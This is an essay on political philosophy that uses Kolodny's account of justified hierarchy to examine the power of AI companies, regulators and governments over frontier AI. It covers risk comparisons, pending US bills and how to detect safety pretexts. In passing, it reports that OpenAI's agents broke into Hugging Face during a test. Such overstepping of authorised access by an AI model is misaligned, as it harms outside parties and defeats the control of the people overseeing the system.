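Suppose that the regulator does not improve safety, so the risk is 2.0% with or without it. The firms' unregulated control still lacks an impersonal justification if the regulated arrangement is clearly less unequal. The people at risk would gain an official whom they could influence through elections, without giving up any safety.

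Whether the regulated arrangement is less unequal depends on the regulator, who would also have power over the public. It probably is if the regulator has to give reasons and can be overruled by courts and dismissed by elected politicians. It is not if the regulator secretly takes instructions from the firms, and in that case a tie would leave the firms' justification intact.

If the risk with the regulator were 2.1%, the firms would do better without it, and they would pass this comparison.

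Suppose the yearly risk under a moratorium is 0.3% if everyone obeys, since dangerous models already exist, and 6% if somebody secretly cheats. The moratorium is then safer than the regulated firms as long as the chance of cheating is below about 26%. Better detection of secret training would therefore strengthen the case for a moratorium, even if nobody changed their mind about the dangers of AI.

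### Uncertain estimates and lost benefits

Nobody can measure these risks to within a fifth of a percentage point. A regulator might be competent and reduce the yearly risk to 1.5%, or it might be incompetent and raise the risk to 2.7%, because companies would trust its approval and relax their own checks. If the chance that it is competent is 75%, the expected risk is 1.8%. At 58%, it is 2.0%, the same as without a regulator, and below 58% the expected risk is lower without one. So a defender of the firms can reasonably argue about how good a particular regulator would be.

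Uncertainty matters less when the same error affects both sides of a comparison. Suppose the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of half a point. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that the regulated firms are safer is only 61%. But much of our uncertainty is about how dangerous the models are, and the models are the same with or without a regulator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to 81%.

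Kolodny doesn't say how sure we have to be that one arrangement is better than another. He treats a known tie as a reason to prefer the less unequal arrangement, and we should probably treat a comparison that is too close to call the same way. Otherwise controllers could keep their power by keeping everyone's estimates vague.

A regulator also has drawbacks, and these count because improving everyone's situation is an impersonal reason too. A catastrophe at the lower end of Bostrom's definition kills 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Reducing the yearly risk of one by 0.2 percentage points would prevent about 2.4 million expected deaths a year. If the regulator delayed medical advances that would have saved more lives than that, its advantage would disappear. A few weeks of testing before each release would be unlikely to do that much harm, but blocking useful models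 for years might.

The same calculation is much less favorable to open release. Its yearly risk is three points higher than the firms', which adds about 36 million expected deaths a year. To offset these by saving lives alone, open release would have to prevent more than half of the world's deaths each year. Altman expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He may be right about the number of good and bad uses, but a single catastrophe could outweigh a vast number of good ones, which is why he excludes catastrophes from the risks he would accept.

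These totals are not enough to settle the matter, because Kolodny also requires fairness to each person. A regulator that prevented two million deaths by denying one country's patients every new treatment would still owe those patients an explanation.

Open release does better if the comparison includes political dangers. Suppose the firms' control carries a 4% yearly risk of a lasting dictatorship, and open release only 0.5%. If a dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe, the combined yearly risks are 6.0% for the firms and 5.5% for open release. But 4% a year is very high, about one chance in three over a decade. Someone who shares Naam's view of concentrated power has to argue either that the risk of dictatorship is roughly that high or that open release carries much less than a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe. A regulator might also reduce the risk of dictatorship, and regulated firms could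 then still be safer than open release.

### Who has to prove what

Valliere's complaint that Kolodny assumes away the less hierarchical alternatives draws on the philosopher Paul McLaughlin. McLaughlin criticises what he calls the "pragmatic argument" for the state, that centralised decisions work better than anything else at achieving whatever we want. He replies that people who make this argument assume that what they know works better than what they don't know. Defenders of the AI companies make the same assumption if they say that the companies have avoided a catastrophe so far and that nobody can tell what a different arrangement would do.

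One reply is that untested arrangements carry risks of their own. A new regulator could approve a dangerous model, and one government could take control of a joint project. Countries can usually reverse a policy that fails, but they might not be able to recover from an AI catastrophe.

That reply is strong against open release, since nobody can recall published weights. It is much weaker as a defence of the present arrangement, which is also nearly untested. A few companies have controlled systems of this kind for only a few years, and the METR reviewers thought Anthropic's risk had been low mainly because its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. A regulator with a veto is new to frontier AI, but governments have licensed medicines and aircraft for most of a century, so it is a more familiar way of handling dangerous products than letting the makers decide.

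Valliere's demand would be unfair if defenders had to rule out every imaginable arrangement, because they could never finish. It would be more reasonable for critics to describe an alternative in enough detail to judge, and for controllers then to show that it would do worse. The controllers should have the harder task because they have most of the evidence. For example, Anthropic could redact what METR found most informative about the pace of the company's research, and an outside critic has no way to get it.

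American courts divide the work similarly when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must use the *least restrictive means* of achieving its purpose. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime for commercial websites to let children see certain sexual material. Opponents suggested that parents could use filtering software instead. The Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. It also noted that the findings about the technology were five years old and might be out of date.

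Under the legal test, the government loses if a milder measure would work equally well, and Kolodny's condition treats ties the same way. But the legal test protects whoever the government restricts, so an AI company could use it to resist a regulator's veto. Kolodny's condition protects everyone else by requiring a defence of the company's power over them. It is also stricter in one way, because an office can fail it if an equally unequal alternative would serve the office's purpose better.

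### Who decides what is feasible

A comparison should include only alternatives that people could actually adopt, but those who control frontier AI have some influence over which ones qualify. Anthropic has drafted its own AI bill and circulated it in Congress. Brockman made a $25 million political donation, for which he later apologised, according to Huxiu. Such influence can also support regulation, as when OpenAI's lobbyists recently endorsed a House proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside the top companies. But a company that helps to defeat a regulator shouldn't be able to justify its power by saying that no regulator is available.

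The philosopher G. A. Cohen described this kind of argument in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992). He imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless the parents pay him, and that they should therefore pay. Both premises are true, but the kidnapper himself makes the second one true.

AI companies are in a more complicated position than the kidnapper. Huxiu reported that Altman told his staff OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for everyone to agree. OpenAI can truthfully say that Anthropic and Google would carry on without it, and each of them can say the same about the other two. But if all three use this excuse, they are describing an obstacle that they create together. They can still point to obstacles they don't create, such as competition from Chinese developers or a shortage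 of qualified inspectors.

An alternative should count as feasible if the only obstacle to it is the controllers' own opposition. Other obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a worldwide moratorium is feasible, but a weaker reason to doubt that an American regulator is, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American law.

Claims about what politicians would never accept can also go out of date quickly. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It still aimed for uniform national rules that would avoid a patchwork of state ones, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*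 (2026) reports. By December, Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### How much power the current proposals would move

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, moves very little power. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

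- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. An auditor will learn things that outsiders previously could not, but the company will still make the final decision on every release.

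Even so, the Accord could help the companies meet the comparative condition. If outside audits reduced the companies' yearly risk from 2.0% to 1.7%, the companies would do better than a regulator that achieved 1.8%. This defence would not last, however, if the regulator could require the same audits and get the same benefit.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, might leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft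 would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court requirement would wrongly put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to prove an imminent danger using evidence that is mostly in the company's hands. If the proof fell short, the company could release the model. A court hearing would protect companies from an official who abuses a veto, which is a real danger, but a law could also do that by letting companies appeal a regulator's refusal.

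The three proposals in Congress would move considerably more power. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how early the government could step in and what the companies would have to do without being told:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep more freedom to choose their own precautions. It therefore falls short of what ARI and its allies asked the Senate for.
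- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would lose its power to release a model on its own judgment, and a delay or a disagreement would leave the model unreleased.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

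The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in covering what companies do before a release. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Limits on capability growth would also affect the companies' power over what gets built next, a power the public cannot escape. But an 18-month wait is long compared with the few months a company's lead usually lasts.

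All three proposals would move power from the companies to the executive branch of the US government. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. If companies already need the administration's informal approval, a written rule could make things more equal, because a court or Congress can hold officials to a rule more easily than to a private understanding. Americans could also vote out a government that used the rule badly, but Brazilians couldn't. A good American regulator would make Brazilians safer, but they would still depend on the decisions of people who don't answer to them. An international body like the one Altman says he prefers could give Brazil's government a vote, but none of the three proposals would create such a body.

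## Keeping the power within the reason for it

A good reason for giving someone power over a dangerous model does not justify everything that person does with it. If restricting the model makes everyone safer, somebody should be able to restrict it, whether a company, a regulator or an international body. It doesn't follow that the same people may trade access for political favours or decide what the model teaches children about religion. It also doesn't follow that the people who hold the power now are entitled to it.

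### Least discretion

Kolodny limits office-holders to *least discretion*. In his undated paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he writes that an official should exercise only as much discretion as serves the impersonal reasons for her office, and none that she could do without while serving those reasons just as well. Wilson observes that this requirement looks harmless but is critical to Kolodny's argument that states and firms can avoid objectionable hierarchy.

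Kolodny describes a boss who has equally good business reasons to keep an employee or fire him. Firing him would wrong nobody. Instead, the boss offers to keep him on if he washes the boss's car. The employee is, if anything, better off than if he had lost his job, but the offer is still wrong, because the boss has this power only for the sake of the business and a clean car does nothing for the business.

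An AI company could do the same thing with access. Suppose the risks and benefits of giving a university early use of a powerful model are about equal, so the company could reasonably agree or refuse. It agrees on condition that the university's president publicly supports the company's bill in Congress. The university has lost nothing that the company owed it. But the company controls access in order to prevent dangerous uses, and the president's endorsement doesn't help with that.

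In another example, a boss who could have refused overtime to everyone gives two hours to one worker and none to a second in the same position. Neither had a right to overtime, but the second has a complaint once the first gets some. Kolodny explains that the boss has already judged this kind of case and loses nothing by applying that judgment to everyone in the same position. By the same reasoning, a company that gives one hospital early access to a model that finds software flaws should give the same access to any other equally exposed hospital, unless it can point to a relevant difference.

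Officials can respect least discretion without following a rulebook. Kolodny accepts that offices exist largely so that someone can judge particular cases. Nobody could list in advance every way a model might be dangerous. But a company that wants to treat like cases alike needs a record of how it decided earlier ones.

### When a decision becomes personal

It may seem odd to object to a decision that would have been acceptable if the official had made it for another reason. Kolodny explains the objection in "Official Corruption", a draft he prepared as a keynote address for the Northwestern University Society for the Theory and Ethics of Politics' *12th Annual Conference* (2018). People who are subject to an office are subject to superior power. They can avoid being subject to the person who occupies it only if that person keeps out what he calls *personalizing influences*. An influence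 on an official's decision is personalizing if it meets three conditions:

1. It expresses the practical or emotional attitudes of the particular person in the office.
2. The office could function well without influences of that kind.
3. It makes a difference, meaning that an official under its influence would decide at least some cases differently from one who had excluded all such influences.

Suppose a chief executive refuses a laboratory access to a model because the laboratory's director once insulted him. The resentment is his own, his office can guard against misuse without it, and it will lead him to refuse some applicants whom another official would accept. All three conditions still hold if this laboratory is so careless that any sensible official would have refused it, because the third condition concerns how he decides across many cases. Kolodny's own example is an official who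 hires his niece because she is his niece, although she was the best candidate.

If the executive sets his resentment aside, the laboratory is still bound by his decision, but, as Kolodny puts it, "it might as well be anyone wielding the power and authority of the office". The decision reflects little about him, so the laboratory is subject to an office, which can't be anybody's superior because it isn't a person. If he decides from resentment, the laboratory is subject to him personally. Everyone else under the office then has the same complaint, including people who gain from the decision.

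This account covers more than bribery. Flattery and gratitude can be personalizing influences even if the official doesn't notice them, and Kolodny suggests in a footnote that laziness may be one too. The account also applies outside government, and Kolodny mentions the warden of a for-profit prison, whose prisoners need this protection as much as those in a public prison because they are just as unable to leave. People whom an AI company exposes to a catastrophe are also unable to leave.

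Officials can keep such influences out of their decisions by stepping aside from a case, putting their investments in a blind trust or arranging not to learn certain facts. For example, an AI company could have its safety staff assess a model before they learn which customers are waiting for it and what those customers would pay.

Some jobs, however, require people to act on their own convictions. Legislators have to rely on their own sense of the public interest, and constitutional judges on their own sense of the law, because there are no agreed criteria for either. Kolodny therefore doesn't count relying on this kind of "personal outlook" as corrupt. An executive who must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release can fairly claim the same exception for his judgment about danger.

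### What a safety reason covers

Companies that control frontier AI decide who gets access, set terms of use, expose other people to risk and steer what gets built next. We can test whether a safety reason covers a particular use of these powers by asking whether anyone would be in more danger if the company didn't use them that way.

The danger of a capability easily justifies withholding that capability, but it may not justify withholding the whole model. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the company might train it to refuse such questions from everyone except vetted laboratories. If that works, the danger no longer justifies keeping the model from everyone else. The company has a better case for withholding the whole model if it can't separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones.

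Safety justifies some of a developer's terms of use, plainly including a ban on using a model to make weapons. A ban on using the model's answers to train a competing model has some basis in safety, because it could slow the spread of dangerous skills, but it would also stop a start-up from training a harmless tax adviser.

The aim of preventing a catastrophe can justify a risky test if the company needs the results to protect people and contains the test properly. It doesn't justify exposing strangers to danger merely to make a model more capable. OpenAI may have needed the results of the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face to protect people, but it clearly didn't contain those tests properly. Safety is also a reason to research safeguards, but it is a reason to speed up work on capabilities only if being ahead makes the world safer.

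Safety doesn't justify most forms of political influence. A company that knows of a danger should tell legislators about it, so safety justifies testimony and evidence, but not campaign donations or bargaining with access. Citizens disagree about which laws are good and should have equal opportunities to persuade one another, so the company can't justify lobbying as safety work by arguing that bad laws are dangerous. In "Official Corruption", Kolodny treats unequal opportunity for influence as a separate complaint from corruption, because a rich donor can have more influence than other voters without corrupting anyone.

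Favouring partners is also outside the reason, unless the favoured company is one whose protection would keep the most people safe.

Preventing a catastrophe is no reason to charge one price instead of another, but a company may not need a reason for its prices. Kolodny argues that a single exchange between buyer and seller creates no hierarchy, since neither takes orders from the other and both are free to leave afterwards. On his theory, prices set in real competition are therefore a minor worry, but prices become a bigger worry if a safety rule keeps competitors out. Suppose a regulator lets only two companies sell a certain medical model because it is dangerous when used carelessly. If those companies then double their prices, they are profiting from power they hold for safety reasons.

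### Whose values a model expresses

The hardest power to classify is the choice of values a model expresses. Some developers publish "constitutions" that describe how their models should behave. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects that these documents help determine what people around the world can say and find out, although no political community has authorised the companies to write them. He doubts better procedures would be enough. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's power to make them.

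A single choice of this kind can have wide effects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the example of COMPAS, software that informs American decisions about whom to detain before trial. If the chief executive of the company that makes it told the engineers to use a different definition of fairness, the change could affect dozens of jurisdictions. Lazar writes that before such software existed, people could influence bail decisions on that scale only through legislatures and courts.

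Defenders of the companies can reply that a model without values is impossible. If a developer refused to choose a model's values, whatever text the model was trained on would determine them. Kolodny's exception for personal outlook also seems to help the defenders' case, since people have no agreed criteria for how an AI should treat moral questions.

But the exception is less convincing for a company than for a legislature. Voters choose a legislator partly for her outlook and can remove her if they come to dislike it. Nobody chose Amodei's or Musk's outlook for this purpose. Safety justifies a company in choosing the values that any safe model needs, such as refusing to help a poisoner, but not a position on abortion or a view about whether to talk a user out of a divorce. On these questions, a company could let users choose or give the public some say. Abiri recommends legal limits on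 the companies' rulebooks and ways for the people affected to challenge and change the rules.

Training a model to defer to its developer may well make it safer, because the developer can then correct its mistakes. But it also gives the developer's executives more power over everyone who relies on the model. A company that justifies this obedience on safety grounds should therefore accept limits on what its executives can order the model to do.

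### Profit and mixed motives

Kolodny's draft gives a reason to think that safety can justify control of frontier AI even if the controllers become very rich, which some people deny. Politicians act from private interest all the time, and we don't resent a baker for selling bread to make a living. Kolodny imagines an official named Dieter who refuses bribes only because he fears prison. Dieter's motive does him no credit, but he decides every case as an honest official would, so the people under him have no grounds to complain of corruption.

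An AI company that holds back a dangerous model only because it fears lawsuits is in Dieter's position. So is one that keeps its weights secret for both safety and profit, as long as concern for safety alone would have led to the same decisions. The relevant question here is whether commercial interest changes what the company does, which is separate from whether the company is sincere.

Suppose a company makes ten release decisions in a year, and concern for safety alone would have led it to delay four. It delays three of those but releases the fourth model on time because a rival is about to launch. Only one of the ten decisions departs from what safety required, and an auditor who examined three at random would miss it 70% of the time. She would be much more likely to find it if she started with the decisions in which caution would have cost the company a lot of money, since profit is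 most likely to have changed those.

Profit is not always a *personalizing* influence. A salaried executive who owns no shares and raises returns because the board told him to may not be expressing any attitude of his own. He can still violate least discretion by shortening a safety test to raise returns, because an investor's wish for a return is not an impersonal reason to do so, and neither is an executive's wish for a bonus.

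A company has a more interesting defence if it needs the money for safety. Kolodny describes a legislator who removes a good provision from a bill to win a donation she needs for re-election. She may honestly believe the public will be better off with her in office, and Kolodny finds it hard to say how this differs from an ordinary political compromise. An AI company could similarly release a profitable model a little early because the revenue pays for safety research and keeps a careful developer in the lead.

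If that is true, the early release need not be corrupt. But a company could describe almost any profitable decision this way. The defence also assumes that everyone is better off if this company stays ahead, so it is only as good as the evidence for the worse-concentration argument. A company that relies on this defence should at least announce beforehand how much of the extra revenue will go to safety research, so that others can check that it does.

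### Employees and bystanders

Kolodny doesn't reject hierarchy in firms. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he assumes that firms have bosses because nobody can write an employment contract that foresees everything. Someone has to settle the details as they arise, and the resulting efficiency can benefit everyone. This is an impersonal reason for giving bosses power, but it doesn't justify every use of that power. A boss can't fairly ask workers to risk their lives so that slightly cheaper fish reach the market, even if doing so would make the firm more productive.

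Kolodny finds a boss's authority more troubling than a liberal state's in one respect. A dispatcher tells her drivers where to go and when to arrive, whereas traffic laws let drivers choose where they are going. A boss's authority is less troubling in other respects, because workers may be able to resign and a democratic state can regulate the firm. Kolodny considers the view that bosses need an impersonal justification and must respect least discretion but don't have to face elections, finds it "not entirely satisfying", and leaves the question open. Other egalitarians are less hesitant, and *Equality, efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace* describes their case for running firms more democratically.

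Efficiency might justify Altman's authority over OpenAI's engineers, who agreed to work for him and can find other jobs. It doesn't justify his power to expose people outside the company to a catastrophe, because they never agreed to that risk and can't escape it by resigning. Their main protection is the state, which helps them only if it is able and willing to overrule him.

### Does being right make someone the boss?

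Even a controller who uses power only as far as a sound reason justifies may lack the right to decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that good judgment can be enough to give someone that right. According to his *service conception* of authority, one person normally has authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act better on the reasons he already has than relying on his own judgment would. A patient who wants to get well does better to follow a pharmacist's instructions than to guess the dose, and the pharmacist doesn't need to be elected to have this authority. Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

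On this view, a customer should follow Anthropic's usage policy if following it would keep him from helping terrorists more reliably than his own judgment would. But the argument justifies little of a controller's power, because it is about whose instructions people should follow, and most people whom an AI company endangers receive no instructions from it. Raz's exception also plausibly covers the question of how much danger humanity should accept in return for the benefits of AI.

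David Estlund's reply to experts who want to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that expertise alone doesn't give someone authority, and that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so no expert can meet that standard just by being right.

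A follower of Raz could object that we sometimes have to obey a person nobody chose. After a plane crash, for instance, passengers should do what a flight attendant says if she is organising help for the injured. Estlund agrees, because he thinks a passenger would be wrong to refuse her authority, and that she therefore has it whether or not the passenger consents. Similarly, engineers who could stop a dangerous model from escaping would not have to wait for a vote. But an emergency justifies authority only while it lasts, and AI companies make decisions about everyone's safety all year round.

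Lazar sets three separate requirements for power: the right people must use it, for the right ends and in the right way. He rejects the view that competence is enough. Using power in the right way includes keeping it to the minimum its purpose requires, which is close to least discretion. It also includes following public rules consistently and letting people challenge decisions and replace those who make them. The right people are those authorised by the people subject to the power, typically through a democratic process. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) applies the same three standards to the algorithms that now connect people to one another, and concludes that such power can be acceptable if it meets them.

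People must also be able to tell whether the powerful are meeting these standards. A government that did everything properly but in complete secrecy would not meet this requirement. By this measure, Anthropic's redactions in METR's November study are a problem even if the company had good safety reasons for them.

Lazar allows that a goal can be important enough to outweigh a lack of authority. In his example, the people with proper authority are set on a deeply unjustified course, and others can do the right thing only by acting without authority. Preventing a catastrophe is important enough. But a controller who relies on this exception has to show that nobody with proper authority could prevent the catastrophe, which is hard to do while lobbying over how much authority a regulator should have.

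Kolodny's position on democracy is less settled. In his replies to critics, he says that a decision can be correct, and can even be the one that representatives ought to make, without being democratic. But as Sharp points out, *The Pecking Order* leaves open whether democracy is necessary, because the other tempering factors might together be enough. Voting may not be sufficient either. Sharp mentions the objection that a slave who helps a million others elect their next master is still a slave. Kolodny's later idea of a higher threshold is firmer about the highest offices of the state, but it doesn't settle whether the head of an AI company passes it.

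### "No one" elected Amodei

Asked who elected him, Amodei answered "No one", according to *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), which presents him as nevertheless explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future. In September he had said he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

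He went further on November 25, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. He replied that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

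Amodei was rejecting rule by machines, but his principle applies equally to people who gain power over others by controlling machines. Preventing a catastrophe is a matter of security, so if security can't make up for a lack of legitimacy, Anthropic's safety reasons can't by themselves entitle him to decide how much danger everyone else should face. He seems to agree with Estlund.

In his defence, no existing election could have given him a mandate. The people who built earlier technologies had none either, and if he resigned, another unelected person would take his place. He has also asked for a regulator that could block his own company's releases. Someone who thinks he shouldn't hold a power and works to transfer it is easier to defend than someone who claims to deserve it.

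Lovely argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with Amodei's project, which he describes as replacing people with machines, and that people would vote against the project if they could. Nobody has tested that prediction, but Amodei can't assume they would vote in favour. Amodei's admission also commits him to more than discomfort. If his authority is only provisional, he should support soon giving public institutions the power to overrule him. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have given the government very little of that power.

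### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic still refused, the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

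The Department could put Estlund's question to Amodei. The president and Congress are responsible for defence and answer to voters at elections, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that makes aircraft doesn't choose the air force's missions, and a general who relies on an AI system can't have its maker deciding during a war which lawful orders the system will carry out. If every supplier added its own conditions, a few executives would be making part of the country's defence policy.

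Anthropic could answer that declining to sell something is different from governing. It gave the military no orders and left it free to buy from other developers. It also had impersonal reasons for both limits. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, which is an ordinary safety reason. He objected to mass surveillance mainly to protect citizens from their own government. Kolodny's theory recognises that kind of reason too, because officials who can watch everyone have much greater power over the people they watch.

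Least discretion also applies to the Department. Officials can exclude risky suppliers to protect military systems from sabotage. Using that power to punish Anthropic for a disagreement over contract terms resembles the boss's demand for a clean car, because such a disagreement is not sabotage. An elected government has a better claim than a company to set defence policy, but its officials still have to use each power for the purpose that justifies it.

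The court's ruling protects Anthropic from retaliation without giving it any authority over military policy. Anthropic needs little authority to turn down one customer who has other suppliers. It would need much more if Claude were so far ahead that the military had no real substitute, or if all the leading developers agreed on the same limits, because its refusal would then work almost like a veto. In either case, Congress should decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could still refuse to take part in something it thought deeply wrong, but it would have a much weaker claim to stop the government from finding or building a replacement.

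## Telling a safety reason from a pretext

The Defense Department called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a court found that the department was retaliating against the company. Its stated reason was a *pretext*, a reason that conceals the real one. Critics suspect that AI companies use pretexts too, and that a company may really be protecting its profits when it says it must keep a model closed or its research secret for everyone's safety.

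### Mistaken reasons and insincere ones

Suppose a laboratory director refuses to publish a method because she believes terrorists would use it, although it is already in undergraduate textbooks. She is sincere, but her reason is unsound. A second director withholds a method that really is dangerous. He says he wants to keep it from terrorists, but he is only waiting for someone to buy it. The reason he gives is sound, but it isn't why he withholds the method.

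Someone could change the first director's mind by showing her the textbook. The second director is right that the method should stay secret, so evidence about the danger would not refute him. But his decision depends on the price, so nobody can rely on him to keep the method secret once a buyer appears.

People on both sides of the AI debate confuse these faults. Critics notice that a company profits from a restriction and conclude that the restriction is unnecessary. Defenders know that the company's staff are honest and frightened, and conclude that the restriction is necessary. Neither conclusion follows, because the company's motives don't affect whether the restriction prevents a catastrophe.

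A person can benefit from power without abusing it. In *Abuse of Power*, the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2025) defines abuse as using power over others in ways that fall outside the purpose of the relationship that gives one that power. A boss who manages people well partly to keep her own job benefits from her power without abusing it. A judge who passes the harsh sentence that an unjust law requires does not abuse his power either.

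A motive still helps predict what someone will do. Kolodny's Dieter is honest only because he fears prison, so anyone who hired him would want to know how he might behave if the police stopped looking. Motives matter even more when outsiders cannot see the evidence. A company that says secret tests show a danger is asking people to trust it, and its interests are relevant to whether they should. If it published the tests, anyone could check whether they show a danger without considering the company's motives.

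### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders have to infer an executive's motives from what a restriction covers and how the company behaves. Every sign of a pretext sometimes has an innocent explanation.

*The restriction is wider than the danger.* If a company withholds even a version of its model that lacks the dangerous skill, the danger doesn't explain why it withholds that version. But a careful company that doesn't yet know where the danger lies may sensibly restrict too much at first.

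*The restriction has no end date.* A company that fears a particular danger should be able to name something that would make the restriction pointless, such as the release of an equivalent open-weight model, while a company that wants a permanent advantage has no reason to. But a restriction with no end date can still have a real safety reason if the danger has no foreseeable end, as with withholding instructions for making smallpox.

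*The rule restricts rivals more than the company proposing it.* A ban on publishing model weights requires no change from a company that never publishes them, so the company's support is weak evidence that it is concerned about safety. However, a sober driver can support a law against drunk driving in good faith, even though the law burdens only people who drink and drive.

*The company drops a precaution when it becomes costly.* This suggests that the company cared less about safety than it claimed. But it may have learned that the precaution didn't work, or that rivals had made it useless. One test is whether the company would accept the same explanation from a rival.

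*The company withholds the evidence.* A company may do this because its case is weak or because the evidence would help someone build a weapon. Withholding suggests a pretext more strongly if the company hides the evidence even from people who couldn't misuse it, or hides only the parts that embarrass it.

*The company resists outside checks.* Someone who sincerely fears a disaster should want to know whether her precautions work. She might still refuse an inspector who is incompetent or likely to leak, but then she can propose a better one.

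### Accepting a cost

The best sign that a company's safety reason is sincere is that the company gives up something it values. Any company can say that safety comes first, but one using safety as a pretext will usually avoid losing money for it. The loss must be real and must fall on the company. Good publicity from a refusal may make up for the lost revenue, and when an executive withholds a medical model from hospitals, most of the harm falls on patients.

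Companies can also show sincerity by saying in advance what evidence would lead them to lift a restriction, publishing findings that embarrass them, or supporting a rule that would bind them more tightly than their rivals.

These signs can be combined with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if a pretext)

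Suppose an observer thinks a company's safety reason is equally likely to be sincere or a pretext. The company then makes a sacrifice that is three times as likely if the reason is sincere. Later, she finds that its restriction covers more than the danger requires, which she considers twice as likely if the reason is a pretext.

| Evidence | Odds of sincerity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 : 1 | 50% |
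| Costly act | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Overbroad restriction | 3 : 2 | 60% |

The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. A more suspicious observer who began at 20% would end at only 27% after the same evidence. Multiplying in this way also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are separate. If the costly act and the overbroad restriction are the same refusal to sell a model to anyone, an observer should ask how likely that refusal is under each explanation and count it once.

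The 60% is the chance that the company is sincere, not the chance that it is right. Suppose the observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the company says that secret tests show it is dangerous. A sincere company would say this about nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones, while an insincere company would say it about every model. After hearing the claim, the observer should think the model 90% likely to be dangerous if she is certain the company is sincere, but only 67% likely if she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. If the company published the tests, she could judge them herself and would hardly need to know its motives.

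### The census question

Courts have long dealt with officials who give one reason and act on another. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court found an official's decision reasonable but ruled against him because the reason he gave did not appear to be his real one.

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records, and predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. The Supreme Court held that Ross could reasonably weigh this uncertain risk against the value of more complete data and decide to ask the question.

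The Court then found, by five votes to four, that his stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record from that time suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The policy director first tried to get Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Justice Department to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. They then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data they supposedly needed.

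The Court didn't forbid the question. It sent the decision back for a genuine explanation, and the government gave up two weeks later.

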